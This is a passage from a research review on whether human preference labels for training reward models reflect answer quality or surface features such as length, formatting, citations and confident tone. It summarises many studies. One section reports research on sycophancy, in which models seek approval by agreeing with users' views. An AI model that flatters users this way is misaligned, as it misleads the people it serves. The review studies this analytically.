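Accuracy on similar pairs hardly changes, so an ordinary test would miss the problem. Only pairs in which the two attributes conflict can show their relative weights. If the differences between responses on the two attributes are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the share of such pairs is $\tfrac{1}{2} - \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. This is 50% at a correlation of 0, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63. Both attributes in this experiment are kinds of quality, so weak overlap also makes it hard to tell one kind of quality from another.

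Their other experiment combines weak overlap with confounding. It uses HH-RLHF, a data set from Anthropic in which some labellers judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and others judged harmlessness on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. An earlier study had added synthetic labels for the mismatched cases, such as helpfulness judgments on the provocative prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how often the prompt type matched the labeller's aim, and trained three reward models that were told the aim. One simply received it as an extra input. Another had a shared representation of the text and a separate output for each aim. The adversarial version also penalised representations from which a second network could guess the aim. Accuracy on mismatched cases was as follows:

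| Prompts that match the aim | Extra input | Separate outputs | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When aim and prompt type always coincided in the training data, all three models scored between 64% and 68% on matched cases but below 55% on mismatched ones. The adversarial method helped when a tenth of the training cases were mismatched, but it did slightly worse than the simplest model when none were. A better training method can therefore make better use of a few mismatched cases, but it still needs some to learn from.

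Neither experiment is evidence about what real labellers respond to, because one used labels computed from a formula and the other used synthetic labels for the mismatched cases.

### Rewriting responses

If the data lacks some combinations of quality and surface features, a researcher can create them. The two versions in a counterfactual pair are meant to differ in only one property, so a preference between them should be due to that property. Language models can write such pairs easily, but they tend to change other properties too.

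Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed a way to cancel these unwanted changes. They developed it to find out what reward models respond to, but the problem is the same with human labellers. Suppose a response $y$ has some feature. A language model first rewrites it without the feature, which gives $\mathrm{Re}(y, 0)$. The model then rewrites that version to put the feature back, which gives $\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)$. The estimated effect is the average of

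$$R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big),$$

where $R$ is the score. The original drops out, and both of the remaining texts have been through the rewriter. Responses that start without the feature go through the same steps in the opposite order.

Reber and colleagues tested whether rewriting film reviews can isolate the effect of one feature on their scores. They chose a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a review starts with a vowel, and added typos to the reviews that start with one. One of these reviews began with "It" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" but also corrected the typos unasked, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite began with "It" again and still scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites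 correctly shows no effect. As the researchers added more typos, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, but the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

The proof that RATE works needs two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of everything else. Correcting typos meets the first condition, since GPT-4o does it in both directions. Rewrites that change length are less likely to meet it, because a model has to add content to lengthen an answer and remove content to shorten one, and rewriting twice may not cancel the difference.

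Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the RATE procedure to make pairs for both human judges and models, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. Their sample pair for length shows how hard it is to vary one feature alone. It starts from a sentence on how exercise helps the heart, muscles and stress, and the longer version adds jogging, cycling, a daily minimum of 30 minutes, and cortisol. Someone who prefers the longer version may like the extra words, the extra facts or the technical vocabulary.

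The wording of the rewrite instruction also matters. Reber and colleagues point out that "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" define different features. They add that there is no objective test of a rewrite's quality, so researchers have to read the rewrites and judge for themselves. Removing a feature from responses that have it can also have a different effect from adding it to responses that lack it. For example, cutting a rambling answer may affect labellers quite differently from padding a terse one.

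### Random assignment

Even a perfectly matched pair can give a misleading result if the labellers who see it are unusual. Randomly assigning pairs to labellers prevents this. Researchers can also randomise the features themselves, as social scientists do in conjoint experiments. In these experiments, people choose between profiles, such as two job candidates, whose attributes vary at random. The usual measure is the average marginal component effect, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines as the average change in the probability that people choose a profile when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed.

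Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt the measure to preference labels. Two responses share all their features except feature $k$, which only one of them has, and the researcher averages the choice rate over the other features:

$$\int \mathbb{E}\big[L(Z_k = 1,\ Z'_k = 0,\ Z_{-k} = Z'_{-k} = z)\big]\, m(z)\, dz.$$

A result of 50% means that the feature made no difference on average. That average can depend on the weighting $m(z)$, which the researcher chooses. For example, if headings help in long guides and annoy people in short replies, the result depends on how many of each the experiment includes.

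Randomising features also creates overlap, since researchers can make correct short answers as common as correct long ones. But choosing at random which responses should be long doesn't ensure that the long versions differ only in length, because whoever writes them may change something else too.

### Quality fixed in advance

The methods described so far can show that a feature affected the labels. To learn whether labellers picked the better response, we need to know which one was better without relying on the labels. Some prompts have a checkable answer. For others, researchers can produce better and worse responses on purpose.

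*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the second approach for 30 legal tasks, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts, which makes a lawsuit's outcome a poor measure of the brief's quality. The researchers used different prompts to make Claude Opus 4.6 write work of three quality levels, and lawyers compared the results. Their comparisons matched the intended order 67% of the time. This suggests that the lawyers noticed something about quality, but a prompt that asks for better work may also lead to longer or tidier work.

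A convincing test must vary quality and surface features separately. For sums or factual questions, a researcher can prepare a correct and a wrong answer, each in a short and a long version, and show labellers every combination. The labeller with weights of 2 and 1 would choose a wrong answer over a correct one 27% of the time when the wrong answer is longer, but only 5% of the time when it is shorter. Under the labelling assumption, the two rates would be equal.

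### A shared bias is stable too

Srivastava and colleagues assume that the relation between quality attributes and reward is stable across labellers and response generators. This assumption does not imply that every stable relation is a sign of quality.

Changing the response generator can give some evidence. If length predicts the labels with one generator but not with another, labellers were probably responding to something that accompanied length. Changing the labellers gives less evidence, because if they all think a longer answer is more thorough, their preference for length will be as stable as their preference for correctness. The JudgmentBench paper notes that raters may converge on surface cues that are only loosely related to quality, so high agreement doesn't show that quality caused the labels. A preference that varies between labellers can still be caused by quality, as when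 experts and beginners want different amounts of detail.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, proved a precise version of this point. In their model, labeller $k$ prefers $A_1$ to $A_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(A_1) - r(A_2) + \theta_k(\delta_1 - \delta_2)\big),$$

where $r$ is quality, $\delta$ is 1 for a response with some attribute and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_k$ is the labeller's bias toward the attribute. If the labellers have judged enough of the same pairs, the labels determine the differences between their biases, but not the average. Suppose three labellers have biases of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 toward bold text. Exactly the same labels would be expected if bold text added 1 to the quality of a response and the labellers' biases were −0.5, 0 and 0.5.

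More votes or more labellers don't remove this ambiguity. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that how much of the shared preference to count as bias is a normative decision that can't be settled from the labels. But the theorem allows quality to be any function of the response. If the researcher already knows that two responses are equally good, perhaps because they differ only in bold type that adds nothing for the reader, the labels on that pair reveal each labeller's bias.

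### Preferences and errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a more general result, which applies even when we know how someone would behave in every possible situation. The paper describes a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The behaviour is $\pi = p(R)$. Observing $\pi$ rules out no reward function, because a planner could produce $\pi$ whatever the reward.

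At least three accounts fit every label from the toy labeller with weights of 2 and 1. The labeller may want correct answers but be biased toward length. It may want both correctness and length, in those proportions, and make no systematic errors. Or it may want short wrong answers and systematically choose the opposite. All three accounts imply the same choices for padded answers, so padding experiments can't distinguish them. An experiment can show that length caused the labels, but calling this an error requires a standard of quality from outside the experiment.

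Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest account doesn't work either. If we reverse both the reward and the planner, the behaviour stays the same and the description is hardly more complex, so simplicity can't separate a preference from its opposite. Accounts in which the person is perfectly rational, or wants nothing, are among the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any reasonable account of human bias is much more complex than these, because it has to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

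The solution is to add normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried several. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and combined this with either the assumption that the person is close to optimal or some tasks where the researcher already knows what the person wants. In tests with simulated agents moving around a grid, learning the agents' biases could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the gain was small compared with the accuracy lost by using a neural network to model planning.

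Questions with checkable answers can help measure labellers' biases, because we can assume that labellers want the correct answer. For example, we could measure their bias toward longer answers on sums and correct for it on essays. This works only if the bias is the same in both cases. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption strong, since people may use different shortcuts for different tasks. Labellers who can check a sum have little need to rely on the length of the answer, so the correction for essays would probably be too small.

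An experiment can help distinguish between explanations only when they predict different responses to it. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove this for a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose the user recognises 90% of successes but also mistakes 30% of failures for successes. Options that succeed 20% and 70% of the time will then seem to succeed 42% and 72% of the time, and the user will act exactly like an unbiased person whose options really have those success rates. If the user has confirmation bias instead, the observer can detect it by forcing an option to fail repeatedly, because an unbiased person would give up on the option and a biased person would keep choosing it. But forced failures reveal nothing about a user who misses some successes and recognises every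 failure.

### What would count for and against the assumption

The labelling assumption predicts that surface features have no effect, so supporting it takes a precise null result. Suppose labellers compare pairs of responses that are equally good by a standard fixed in advance, and choose the longer one 50% of the time. With 100 independent labels, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so there could still be a sizeable length bias, but with 2,400 it falls to two points. Similar results for formatting and tone would strengthen the case, but no experiment can cover every surface feature.

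Padding a response with empty text can test for a bias toward length, but it also lowers quality because it wastes the reader's time. A labeller who cares only about quality should therefore prefer the unpadded version. If labellers split evenly between the two versions, a bias toward length may be cancelling out their dislike of padding.

One clear effect of a surface feature that adds nothing to quality is enough to refute the assumption that only quality caused a group's labels. For example, labellers might choose wrong answers more often when those answers are longer, in an experiment that randomised length and kept the claims the same. The result would be inconclusive if the longer answers also contained more facts, or if the standard of quality allowed credit for length.

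Either result applies most directly to the labellers and the kinds of question in the experiment.

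## Which features go with human choices in existing preference data?

Regressions on existing labels show which features go with people's choices and how strongly, but they can't establish what caused those choices. Researchers have run such regressions on crowdworkers' ratings, votes on public leaderboards and Reddit upvotes.

### Agreeing with the user

An early example concerned sycophancy, the tendency of a model to seek people's approval in unwanted ways. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. For each pair, GPT-4 compared the two responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's own views. They coded each comparison as $\phi_i = 1$ if the first response had more of feature $i$, $-1$ if the second had more, and 0 if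 they were similar, and then fitted

$$P(\text{first response preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big).$$

This is a Bayesian logistic regression. Its prior is that each effect $\alpha_i$ is probably close to zero and as likely to be negative as positive. The regression then updates this prior using the labels.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, and a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but the effects add up. A response with one advantage of that size wins 56% of the time, and a response with five wins 77%.

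Matching the user's views was one of the features that best predicted which response people preferred. This held when Sharma and colleagues left out a sixth of the data or one of the other features, although assertiveness was sometimes more predictive. People were also more likely to prefer truthful responses when other features were equal.

It is unclear how much of this is sycophancy. GPT-4 judged which response agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". If a user mentions being vegetarian, a vegetarian recipe fits that description and is also the better response, so the coefficient mixes this kind of helpfulness with flattery. GPT-4 also judged truthfulness, and if it missed errors that the labellers noticed, the analysis may have attributed their effect to other features. Removing a feature from the list shows how much the results depend on it, but can't show how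 they would change if the list included a feature nobody had thought of.

### Finding features without a list

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to find features without choosing them in advance. The method converts each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to reconstruct this difference from 32 features, only about four of which may be active for any pair. This limit encourages each feature to capture one recognisable difference between responses, such as the use of emojis. The feature's sign shows which response has more of it.

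GPT-5 looks at five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what they have in common. A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the description if the results don't correlate with the feature. They then run a separate logistic regression for each remaining feature to see how well it predicts the labels, controlling for the difference in length.

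The earlier steps find how the paired responses differ, which Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences. Only the last step uses the labels, to find expressed preferences, the features that predict which response people chose. If the two responses in every pair had the same formatting, the labels could not be used to detect a preference for formatting, however strong it was. Measurable preferences vary between data sets, even when the topic is similar. For both PRISM and Community Alignment, people were asked to have conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models, and they differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's came from a single model told to write four responses with diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

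Movva and colleagues analysed seven data sets and concentrated on five. These are the largest effects in each, in percentage points of win rate:

| Data set | Largest positive effect | Largest negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text: +19 | Refusing the request: −31 |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions: +36 | Prose instead of lists: −48 |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral language without swearing: +14 | Uncertainty or deflection: −14 |
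| PRISM | An informative answer of several sentences: +44 | Answering only "yes": −32 |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice: +31 | A brief reply without substance: −12 |

Many of these effects concern substance, as the labelling assumption would predict. But direct, relevant answers and structured formatting both predicted preferences consistently across data sets. If we identified quality by its stability, as CROME's causal graph suggests, structured formatting would look as much like quality as relevance does. Other preferences changed direction between data sets; responses with flippant jokes tended to win on Reddit and LMArena but lose in HH-RLHF. People also differ within a data set. Community Alignment's labellers strongly favoured lists on average, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

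A large effect can also be misleading. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability won 34 points less often, although three quarters of the labellers described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that the labellers were probably rejecting irrelevant answers rather than sustainability itself. One user had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event and another for help building a website, and the losing responses brought up the environment unprompted. A reward model trained on these labels might still learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

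Formatting on LMArena could have a similar explanation. The regressions controlled for length but not for which model wrote the response, so some of the 19 points may come from better models also using more headings and bold text. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure their features causally affect preferences. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because correctness might dominate those labels and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Their results therefore can't show how much formatting matters compared with correctness.

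### Votes against refusals

The strongest effect on LMArena was a preference against refusals. In the clearest examples, a user asks for sexual or otherwise harmful content and votes for the model that complies over the one that refuses. Responses that avoided sexual content also won 14 points less often, even after Movva and colleagues excluded pairs with an explicit refusal.

Unlike Arena's voters, labellers for two other data sets tended to prefer responses that didn't help with harmful requests. In HH-RLHF, responses that helped with violent or illegal requests had a 14-point lower win rate. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set about safety, responses that fulfilled harmful requests had a 34-point lower win rate. Arena's voters write their own prompts and want an answer, whereas some of HH-RLHF's labellers were judging harmlessness.

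Movva and colleagues call the LMArena votes misaligned. They reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the most extreme examples and trained reward models on the relabelled data. Accuracy on a safety test, where guessing would give 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. The votes evidently contained a consistent preference for unsafe answers. Whether this violates the labelling assumption depends on the standard of quality, because a vote against a refusal is correct by the user's standard but a systematic mistake by a developer's safety standard. The vote is not a response to a surface feature under either standard, since a voter has to read an answer to know that it is a refusal.

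### Bold text and varied vocabulary

The effect of formatting is easier to study when the analysis also accounts for the model that wrote each answer. Zilinskas and colleagues did this with 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They used only votes with a clear winner and the text that users could see when they voted. Like LMSYS's style control, their regression adds differences in presentation to the Bradley–Terry model. They measured these differences in standard deviations and reported the results as changes in the odds of winning. A 19% increase in the odds raises an even chance of winning to 54%.

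| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The estimates shrink because answers with a lot of bold text also tend to be long and to have headers and lists. The last column uses slightly fewer votes, but this has little effect on the estimate for bold text, whose middle figure would be +20.4% on those votes. With all 13 features included, the effect of lists is no longer statistically significant, and a one-standard-deviation increase in length raises the odds by 8.3%.

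Varied vocabulary had a larger effect than any kind of formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues counted the share of distinct words in each stretch of 50 words and averaged it over the answer. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure went with 16.8% higher odds of being chosen. The measure is almost unrelated to length, and the effect remained when they removed common function words or capitalised words, which include most names. But a more detailed answer also needs more varied words, so voters may have liked the detail and paid no attention to the vocabulary.

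Differences between models explain much of the raw association between these features and human choices. Without the model ratings, the estimated effect of bold text rises from +11.0% to +29.1%, and that of vocabulary from +16.8% to +32.3%. The ratings account for each model's usual quality and style, but not for the differences between its better and worse answers. If a model uses more bold text when it has more to say, the estimate for bold text will still include some of the effect of the extra content.

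Adjusting for all 13 features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

### Is presentation bias or signal?

Zilinskas and colleagues tested in several ways whether these adjustments remove a bias or useful information about quality. Models that format more have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60 before the adjustment for formatting and 0.46 after it. The remaining correlation might mean that stronger models format more, but the adjusted and unadjusted ratings come from the same votes, so it could also reflect a bias that the adjustment missed.

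When the models were divided into three tiers by rating, the effect of bold text was +20.3% in the bottom tier and +13.5% in the top one. Formatting may help weak answers more, but the votes themselves determine the tiers. The models with the most formatting also lost the most from the adjustment, with a correlation of −0.98, but this only confirms that the adjustment works as designed.

External benchmarks offer a more independent test of whether voters' liking for formatting is a bias, since removing a bias might bring the ranking closer to other measures of capability. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks tested. The correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, fell from 0.717 to 0.703 with the formatting adjustment and to 0.635 with the full one. For GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the corresponding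 figures were 0.753, 0.741 and 0.664. Each comparison covered only 10 to 38 models, and no difference was statistically clear.

Even a clear fall wouldn't show that formatting improves answers. Voters biased toward bold text, like the toy labeller who gave some weight to length, could rank models more accurately if the more capable models use more bold text.

The effect of formatting depends on the task. Code blocks raised the odds that a response was preferred by 13.1% for coding requests and lowered them by 6.1% for writing requests, as we would expect if voters care about usefulness. This comparison is exploratory because simple keyword rules identified the tasks and left about a third of the prompts unclassified.

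The other pattern suggests that bold text is partly a cue. With all features included, bold text raised the odds of an answer being chosen by 15.8% when people voted after one exchange, but by only 3.1% when they voted after several. The effect of vocabulary fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%. People who have seen more of a model's work may rely less on how an answer looks. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have different aims or questions.

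### Charts, citations and expert labellers

On other platforms, the countable features are more closely tied to content. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 votes from 779 users who had submitted their own data for two AI agents to analyse. Reports with more figures and tables won more often, as did those that took longer to produce, even after controlling for the model. In Scale AI's chat comparisons, a long wait could be a cue unrelated to quality, but an agent that runs for longer may also do more analysis. Similarly, a chart can contain a finding or only be decoration. Voters most often said they chose a report because it was more complete, which is compatible with either quality or surface features causing the preference.

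Citations provide a sharper test because researchers can check whether a source supports the claim it accompanies. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzed votes on models that search the web and reported a coefficient of 0.29 for citations that supported a claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. If voters had been checking the sources, irrelevant citations should have helped much less than supporting ones. Most likely, many voters saw citations as a sign of reliability and didn't open them. However, answers with more citations may also make more claims, which voters may have wanted.

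Researchers seem to be more careful. *SciArena* (2025) reports that researchers comparing literature-based answers on a similar platform clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. Length also mattered less to them, with a coefficient of 0.141, compared with 0.25 in Chatbot Arena, 0.27 in an arena for questions about images and 0.33 in Search Arena.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, made by 102 researchers. They used a mixed-effects model, a regression that lets effects vary between groups, such as subjects and pairs of models. They controlled for how much of each answer's content was missing from the other one. Each figure is the change in the chance of winning for a one-standard-deviation increase:

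| Feature | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Content that the other answer lacks | +4.2 |
| Variety of sources cited | +1.8 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) |

The researchers preferred a wider range of sources but fewer citations overall. Length had a positive effect in SciArena's own analysis, but that effect disappeared here. This suggests that longer answers won partly because they contained something extra, as the labelling assumption would predict.

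In a second data set, with 169 comparisons by people with PhD-level training, Hou and colleagues again found a preference for fewer but more varied citations. Labellers also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

These results are some of the best observational evidence for the assumption, but they don't show that expertise made the difference, because scientists on SciArena asked different questions from the public on Search Arena and saw different answers. Also, the measure of extra content only compares wording and meaning, so it would count an irrelevant digression as extra content just as it would a relevant result.

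### Predicting labels without reading the answers

A predictor of people's choices sometimes does about as well without access to the answers as with it. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited EmoPrefer, a data set in which people watch a video and choose the more accurate of two descriptions of the emotions in it. Seven AI systems wrote the descriptions, and each pair came from two different systems. The audit used 1,625 pairs, each labelled by one person.

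A simple regression given only the lengths of the two descriptions and which systems wrote them scored 65.8 on a measure similar to accuracy, where guessing gives about 50. A 7-billion-parameter language model trained to read the descriptions scored 66.5, and one that also received the video and sound scored 66.8. Neither language model was given the systems' identities, but both could probably infer them from the style, since a classifier using only word frequencies identified the system 99.5% of the time.

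Length was only weakly related to human choices. On its own it gave a score of 56.1, while the identity of the systems gave 65.5. The systems' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%, and always choosing the system with the higher win rate matched the human label in 66% of pairs.

Careful labellers could produce the same result, so it doesn't show that the labellers ignored the videos and chose a style they liked. Suppose one system describes the emotion correctly in 80% of videos and another in 50%, independently of each other. A labeller checks both descriptions, chooses the correct one if only one is correct, and otherwise tosses a coin. The better system then wins $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 65\%$ of the time. A predictor that always chooses that system will be right in 65% of pairs without seeing the videos, even though only accuracy influences the labeller.

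The audit by Yang and colleagues shows that a model can score highly on this benchmark without checking the descriptions against the video, but it explicitly doesn't conclude that human preferences are a matter of style. It can't establish whether the successful systems were more accurate or just wrote more appealingly. When Yang and colleagues trained a model to ignore length and the systems' win rates, its score fell to 50.5. The labels may contain little information about accuracy, or the training may have removed this information along with the style. Yang and colleagues recommend balancing the data so that each system in a pairing wins equally often, and having several people label each pair.

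### When single features hardly matter

In some data, surface features barely predict the labels. Oprea and Bâra (2026) examined HH-RLHF, which has about 160,800 training pairs, in *Preference learning in shades of gray*. Preferred responses were on average only 16 characters, or about three words, longer than rejected ones. The correlation with preference was about 0.017 for positive sentiment and −0.007 for polite phrases. Refusals were almost equally common among preferred and rejected responses.

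This is evidence against the idea that labellers simply choose the longest or friendliest answer. But length does predict votes in several arenas, so the data set matters a lot. The measurements may also understate some effects. HH-RLHF stores each response together with the preceding conversation, and the reported average length of about 950 characters suggests that Oprea and Bâra measured the whole text. The shared conversation doesn't affect the difference in length between two responses, but it would make them look more alike in sentiment, politeness and refusals than they were.

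Several weak features can also predict choices better together than separately. Oprea and Bâra gave ten language models four additional inputs: length, toxicity, whether the response was a refusal, and how similar it was to the prompt. They measured performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Adding all four inputs raised the best model's AUC from 0.74 to 0.84, while adding only length raised it to 0.77 and adding only toxicity raised it to 0.80. They attribute the improvement to combinations of features that matter in particular contexts.

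The improvement doesn't show that surface features influenced the labellers. Avoiding toxic language and staying close to the question are arguably aspects of quality. All four inputs also come from text the models already had, so adding them may just have made existing information easier to use. Tone could still have influenced the labellers despite the weak correlations, because opposite preferences on different prompts could cancel out, as with conciseness in summaries and stories.

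## How do human choices change when a single feature is altered?

Researchers have asked people to judge answers altered in length, tone or agreeableness, but most of these experiments changed other things too. The most informative experiment on expert labellers altered length.

### Lawyers and longer drafts

JudgmentBench, a study by Yang and colleagues, asked 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience to compare AI-written legal drafts. The prompts used to generate the drafts specified three quality levels (excellent, good and intermediate) on six dimensions, including analytical depth, completeness and nuance. In 1,530 comparisons, the lawyers chose the draft from the higher level 66.9% of the time, but that draft was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs. Excellent drafts were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones for the same task.

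If the lawyers had always picked the longer draft, they would have matched the intended order almost every time. They matched it 66.9% of the time, which a moderate preference for either quality or length could explain. How much the drafts differed in quality is also unclear. Lawyers from the same group scored drafts with checklists that legal experts had written for each task, and the higher-level draft scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The checklists may have been too coarse, since about three quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties. Or the drafts may have differed more in length than in anything a legal expert would look for.

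Yang and colleagues then created the missing kind of pair, in which the weaker draft is longer. They kept the excellent draft, with $w_E$ words, and replaced the weaker one, with $w_B$ words, by a new draft with a target length of

$$T = 2w_E - w_B.$$

For example, if the excellent draft had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new draft would have about 2,000, which would reverse the 500-word gap. The same model wrote the new draft from the same quality instructions plus a word target. The researchers accepted the first complete draft that was longer than the excellent one and within 5% of $T$. If a draft didn't meet these conditions, they adjusted the requested length and tried again.

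Twelve of the original lawyers returned and made 300 judgments, each on a new version of a pair they had already judged. The two drafts appeared in random order.

| Excellent draft compared with | Judgments | Excellent draft chosen originally | Chosen after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate draft | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good draft | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Either | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

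The overall drop was 26.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3 to 41.1. After the reversal, the lawyers chose the supposedly weaker draft more than half the time.

To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps the excellent draft exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If $L$ is the contribution of length and $Q$ that of everything else, the two win rates are

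$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes $Q$, and adding them removes $L$:

$$L = \frac{0.703 - 0.437}{2} = 0.133, \qquad Q = \frac{0.703 + 0.437}{2} - 0.5 = 0.070.$$

The excellent draft originally won 20.3 percentage points more often than chance. Length accounts for 13.3 of those points, or about 66%, and other differences account for the remaining 7.0. If the drafts were equally long, the excellent one should win 57% of the time. Length's share is nearly the same, 65%, in the log-odds of the Bradley–Terry model, where the same win rates give 0.56 for length and 0.30 for the other differences.

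The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 5.7 to 20.5 points for length and 0.7 to 13.2 points for the remainder. They come from resampling the 12 lawyers, which doesn't account for several judgments being about the same task, so the real uncertainty could be larger. The evidence that anything besides length mattered in these pairs is therefore rather weak.

The split also doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased toward length, because it assumes that the rewriting changed only length. A model writing 2,000 words instead of 1,000 will probably cover more points, and completeness was one of the six dimensions that defined quality. Some of the new "intermediate" drafts may therefore have been as good as the excellent ones. In that case, lawyers who cared only about quality would also have changed their choices, and $L$ would include some of the effect of quality. Conversely, if the model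 reached its target by repeating itself, the new drafts were worse than the old ones, and $L$ underestimates the lawyers' bias toward length. Checklist scores for the new drafts would help distinguish these explanations.

In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the higher-level draft 64.0% of the time when the gap in length was smallest (3 to 337 words), then 67.1% and 70.7% as the gap grew, and 65.7% when it was largest (962 to 3,171 words). A regression showed no clear trend ($p = 0.21$). If the lawyers had rewarded every extra word or point of analysis, we would expect a steady rise. The figures fit better with a habit of choosing the longer draft when in doubt, however much longer it is. But a very long draft also takes longer to read, which may cancel out the value of its extra content.

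### Planted errors

*Style Over Substance: Evaluation Biases for Large Language Models* (Wu and Aji, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that controlled quality more directly. GPT-4 answered 40 general questions in 12 ways, with and without factual errors, language errors and a short word limit. Wu and Aji checked the answers by hand and edited those that didn't follow the instructions. Crowdworkers and 20 experts compared the answers, and Wu and Aji converted the results into Elo ratings. On this scale, which comes from chess, a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%, with ties counting as half a win.

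| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct facts, poor grammar | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

Both groups rated the correct, full-length answer highest, so quality had some effect on both, but the effect was small among crowdworkers. Their ratings imply that this answer would score 59% against one with several major errors, such as advising ten cups of coffee a day for stress. It would score 67% against an equally correct answer half as long. The long answer with major errors would score 58% against the short correct one. Poor grammar lowered an answer's rating about as much as several major errors did.

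The experts' ratings imply the reverse. The correct answer would score 83% against the one with major errors, and even the short correct answer would score 69% against it. The experts had master's degrees from English-speaking countries, so their expertise was in reading English rather than in the subjects of the questions. They also made only 200 comparisons in total, so their ratings are imprecise.

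People's preference for longer answers is harder to interpret than their tolerance of errors, because a 100-word answer can include details that a 50-word answer leaves out, and a reader may reasonably want them. Preferring bad advice to brief good advice is harder to defend, although some crowdworkers probably didn't notice the errors.

### Confident wording

People miss some errors more easily when the writer sounds sure. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used hidden instructions to make language models answer cautiously or assertively, and in simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers gave the answers overall scores, another marked specific errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also labelled 300 examples for each type of error themselves, because the instructions might have changed the true number of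 errors.

Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the difference was larger for assertive answers. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Hosking and colleagues concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. The cautious instructions raised refusals from 3.5% to 24% of answers, but the researchers excluded refusals, so the comparison doesn't simply reflect a dislike of models that won't answer.

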